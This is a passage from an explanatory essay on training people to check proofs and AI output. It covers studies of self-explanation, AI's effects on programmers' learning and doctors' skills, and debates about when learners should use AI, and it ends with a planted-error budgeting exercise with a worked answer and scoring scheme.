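1. Identify the main idea of the line.
2. Explain why the line is true, using earlier lines or your own knowledge.
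3. Ask why the author needs it at this point.
4. Note any question you still have, and see whether your explanation answers it.

The training also warns against two habits that are easy to mistake for explaining. Take the earlier proof that the square of an odd number is 1 more than a multiple of 8, which includes the step "*k*(*k* + 1) is even". A reader might respond in three ways:

- **Paraphrasing:** "So you can divide *k*(*k* + 1) by two."
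- **Monitoring:** "OK, I follow that."
- **Self-explanation:** "*k* and *k* + 1 are neighbours, so one of them is even. The proof needs this because four times an even number is a multiple of 8."

Only the self-explanation adds a reason. Loughborough University has turned the training into a booklet, with examples and practice proofs, that takes about 20 minutes to work through.

Hodds and colleagues ran three experiments with mathematics undergraduates at Loughborough. In the first, 38 students chosen at random received the training and 38 others read about the history of right-angled triangles. All of them then read a proof about prime numbers, commenting aloud on each line, and answered questions with the proof still in front of them. The trained students averaged 18.2 out of 28, compared with 14.2 for the others, and gave about twice as many real explanations.

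The second experiment tracked the eye movements of 28 students. After the training, students moved their eyes between lines more often, as research mathematicians do.

The third experiment took place in ordinary lectures, where 107 first-year students spent 15 minutes on either the training or a booklet about time management. The trained students again did better, but their advantage was less than half as large as in the first experiment, relative to the spread of scores. It had shrunk only slightly 20 days later, when the students read a different proof.

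These experiments tested whether students understood correct proofs, not whether they could find mistakes, though the training could plausibly help with both. One of the test proofs, as printed in the paper's appendix, replaces (2*j* + 1)² with 4*j*² + 4*a* + 1, where the *a* should be a *j*. Explaining where each term comes from would expose the error, which a reader skimming the algebra could miss, but nobody measured how many students noticed it.

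The students also knew the mathematics that the proofs required. Someone who doesn't know it may invent an explanation that sounds right. Hodds and colleagues cite research in which students who gave more false explanations of a biology text understood less.

### Learning with an AI assistant

An AI assistant can supply the reasons that self-explanation makes readers work out themselves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how this affects learning. They recruited 52 programmers, most with years of experience, who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write both programs. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

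The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower than the group without it, on a 27-point scale. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 is closer to 15% of 27. The group with AI was not significantly faster, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs, the skill that matters most for checking. Shen and Tamkin suggest this is because programmers without AI had to fix more errors themselves. Those programmers typically ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and had to understand how Trio works to fix some of them.

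Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of 24 people in the AI group and sorted them by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
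| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it take over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people who handed the checking to the AI were the slowest and learned the least. But the groups were very small, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked follow-up questions may have been more curious, or those who kept asking for fixes may have been struggling from the start.

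The trial also lasted only about an hour, and the programmers didn't need to learn Trio for their jobs. It shows that access to AI can reduce what people learn from a new task, but it didn't measure how a programmer's skills change over several years. The assistant used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when an agent does the whole task, but they didn't test this.

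Another study found a similar pattern, and the cause is similarly uncertain. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round. People asked for help more often when it cost less.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, signs of AI use in their practice records were associated with slower improvement, but this was not true of users who had been on teams for two elite contests. These users may have used AI to support their practice while others used it to replace practice, or the contests may have selected people who would have improved anyway.

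Employers and schools can easily miss such effects because they see the finished work but not what its author can do alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data are much better at recording how people use the skills they have than how they learn new ones. It doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

### Experts who stop practising

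People may also lose a skill they already have. Doctors use colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that points out possible growths. The study looked only at examinations that the doctors did without AI. They found an adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the clinics introduced the AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

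If the patients were otherwise alike, the doctors would have missed adenomas in about 60 more people per thousand. But the examinations weren't assigned at random. If doctors tended to use the AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer adenomas without it even if their skill hadn't changed. The time of year could also have made a difference.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth, or polyp, of 5 millimetres or more:

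| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary.

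The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. That period was about 17 months after the first, and the ordinary experience doctors gained in between may have hidden any harm from the AI. Neither study tested reasoning, so the results apply more directly to someone scanning pages for errors than to someone following a proof.

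### Can people learn to check without learning to do?

*AI in the workplace vs. AI in education* (Turner, 2026) summarises the psychologist Daniel Willingham's argument that students should use AI only for things they already do well. At work, people need the finished report, so it makes sense to use AI to produce it, but a teacher assigns an essay so that the student will practise thinking, and nobody needs the essay itself. Willingham compares AI to a calculator. Someone who has mastered arithmetic can use one for the sums in an algebra problem, but someone learning algebra shouldn't let it do the algebra. Turner would extend this argument to junior staff who are still learning their jobs.

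The programming trial partly supports Willingham, since the people who let AI write all their code learned little. But the seven who asked only about concepts were also using AI for something new to them, and they did much better. These results would fit a less strict rule, that students can ask AI for explanations but should do the part they are trying to learn themselves. This rule is only a reasonable guess, because it relies on the results of seven people.

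Others try to teach checking directly. Hodds and colleagues believe that many students can already reason about proofs and fail mainly because they don't read thoroughly. MIDAS's guide *Checking AI Output* teaches researchers which mistakes to look for, such as an AI summary that cites a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't make. It argues that telling people to be more careful isn't enough.

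Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* (2026) gives some support to both sides. The company used an AI interviewer to ask 129 people on its courses how they check Claude's answers. Of the 62 who named an obstacle, more mentioned not knowing the subject than anything else, including lack of time. Some people who couldn't program had Claude build software and couldn't tell good code from bad. This fits Willingham's view that people need to know the subject first.

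Many people found ways to check work they could not fully follow. About half compared Claude's work with something outside the conversation, such as a document, a test or another person's opinion. One person watched gardening videos so they could judge Claude's advice about a garden. Eighteen described a mistake they had caught too late, and half of them said they had changed how they worked. Some now make Claude quote its source before it recommends anything.

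The interviews don't show how well these methods work. The participants were volunteers, mostly frequent AI users, and they could describe only the mistakes they had eventually noticed. Anthropic sells Claude and the courses promote it, so the company has an interest in people believing they can learn to check Claude's answers.

The two sides are partly talking about different people. A student has years to learn algebra and loses something if AI does the exercises. The committee member will never be able to write a 166-page proof about fluids, and a rule against using AI for unfamiliar work doesn't help them check one. Training in reading can help them make better use of the mathematics they know, but it can't fill the gaps in their knowledge.

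Teachers can combine the two approaches. A class could spend 20 minutes trying to prove a theorem and then judge an AI system's proof of it. Students who failed would at least know where the difficulty lies, but a failed attempt can also mislead, as it did for the student in Selden and Selden's study who misread an argument.

### Ways to practise

Several other teaching methods are promising, but the evidence for most of them is weaker than for self-explanation.

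**Finding planted errors.** A teacher introduces an error into one step of a correct piece of work and asks learners to find it. The trial with physicians in Pakistan used planted errors to measure how well people checked AI advice, but it didn't test whether practising on such errors makes people better at finding real ones. MIDAS suggests a related exercise in which researchers compare five citations from something they wrote with AI against the sources. This teaches the habit of checking, but five citations are too few to show that the rest are sound.

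When a student hands in a program that an AI system wrote, the teacher can ask the student to explain aloud what it will do with an empty file. A student who has only run the program on ordinary files may not know. Shen and Tamkin cite research in which interviewing programming students about their code helped them learn. Those interviews were for an introductory course, and explaining code that an AI system wrote may be harder.

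**Predicting before looking.** MIDAS advises researchers who review a paper to write down their own assessment before asking an AI system. The medical trials described earlier tested how answering first affects the case at hand, but not whether doing this for months makes people better checkers.

**Working as an apprentice reviewer.** Volunteers check each addition to the Mathlib library. According to the Lean community's *Mathlib reviewers*, experienced contributors comment on an addition, and once they consider it ready, a maintainer gives it a final review. A reviewer can therefore compare their judgment with that of someone more experienced. In March 2026, Mathlib contributors spent four days in Stockholm at the first Mathlib Reviewer Bootcamp. Hannah and Rida, who attended as graduate students, describe it in *Our Experience at the Mathlib Reviewer Bootcamp 2026*. Hannah had never reviewed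 an addition before and wasn't sure she could give useful feedback. Their account explains why such training appeals to newcomers, but it doesn't measure whether reviewers miss fewer mistakes afterwards.

Schools have begun to treat checking as a subject too. The draft AI literacy framework that the European Commission and the OECD published in 2025 includes deciding whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces. That is a sensible goal, but pupils could learn to recite it without getting better at finding mistakes, so a school would need to test them on actual work.

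### An exercise to try

Here is a planted-error exercise that takes six minutes and needs only simple arithmetic. A choir has asked an AI system whether it can afford to rehearse twice a week. Spend the first minute on these facts, which are all correct, and write down what the answer will depend on:

- All 80 members answered a survey about which evenings they could come. They could choose as many as they liked.
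- Tuesday got 36 votes and Thursday got 28.
- Everyone who can come on at least one of these evenings will pay a single fee of £15 for a ten-week term.
- Last year the hall cost £40 an evening. It has since raised its price by 25%, but now gives choirs 20% off the new price.

Learners then take five minutes to judge the AI system's argument. They mark any step that doesn't follow and write down why. They judge each step as if the earlier ones were right, so that one mistake doesn't lead them to mark every later step wrong. Any step they haven't marked when the time runs out counts as accepted.

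1. Tuesday suits 36 of the 80 members, or 45%.
2. Thursday suits 28 of the 80 members, or 35%.
3. At least one of the two evenings therefore suits 64 members.
4. If 64 members pay £15 each, the choir will collect £960.
5. An evening in the hall will still cost £40, because the discount cancels the price rise.
6. Two evenings a week for ten weeks makes 20 evenings.
7. The hall will therefore cost £800 for the term.
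8. The fees will cover the hall, with £160 left over.

The planted error is in step 3. The sum is correct, but a member who chose both evenings counts twice. If 20 members chose both, only 44 would pay, and the choir would collect £660. The choir needs 54 paying members to cover the hall, so the conclusion holds only if no more than ten chose both. The director can check that number in the survey.

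Step 5 is correct, but it is included to test whether people will wrongly reject it. A 25% rise takes £40 to £50, and a 20% cut brings it back to £40. Many people remember that a 20% rise and a 20% cut don't cancel out, and may think the same applies here.

Score 7 points for marking step 3 with the right reason, and lose 1 point for every correct step you marked as wrong. Marking step 3 for the wrong reason scores nothing. Here are some possible results, assuming the reason for step 3 is right:

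| Steps marked as wrong | Score |
|---|---|
| Only 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 5 | 6 |
| None | 0 |
| All eight | 0 |
| Only 5 | −1 |

Without the penalty, someone could get full marks by objecting to everything.

A teacher who repeats the exercise should include some arguments with no error. Otherwise learners will know there is always an error to find and stop looking once they have found it. The teacher should also ask a colleague to check each argument first, in case the AI system made an unintended mistake in one of the "correct" steps.

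To test whether the practice works, the teacher could give it to a random half of the class and have the other half spend the same time on ordinary exercises. Both halves would then judge new arguments containing real mistakes by AI systems. If the practice had only made people more suspicious, they would mark more steps as wrong, but the penalty would keep their scores from rising.
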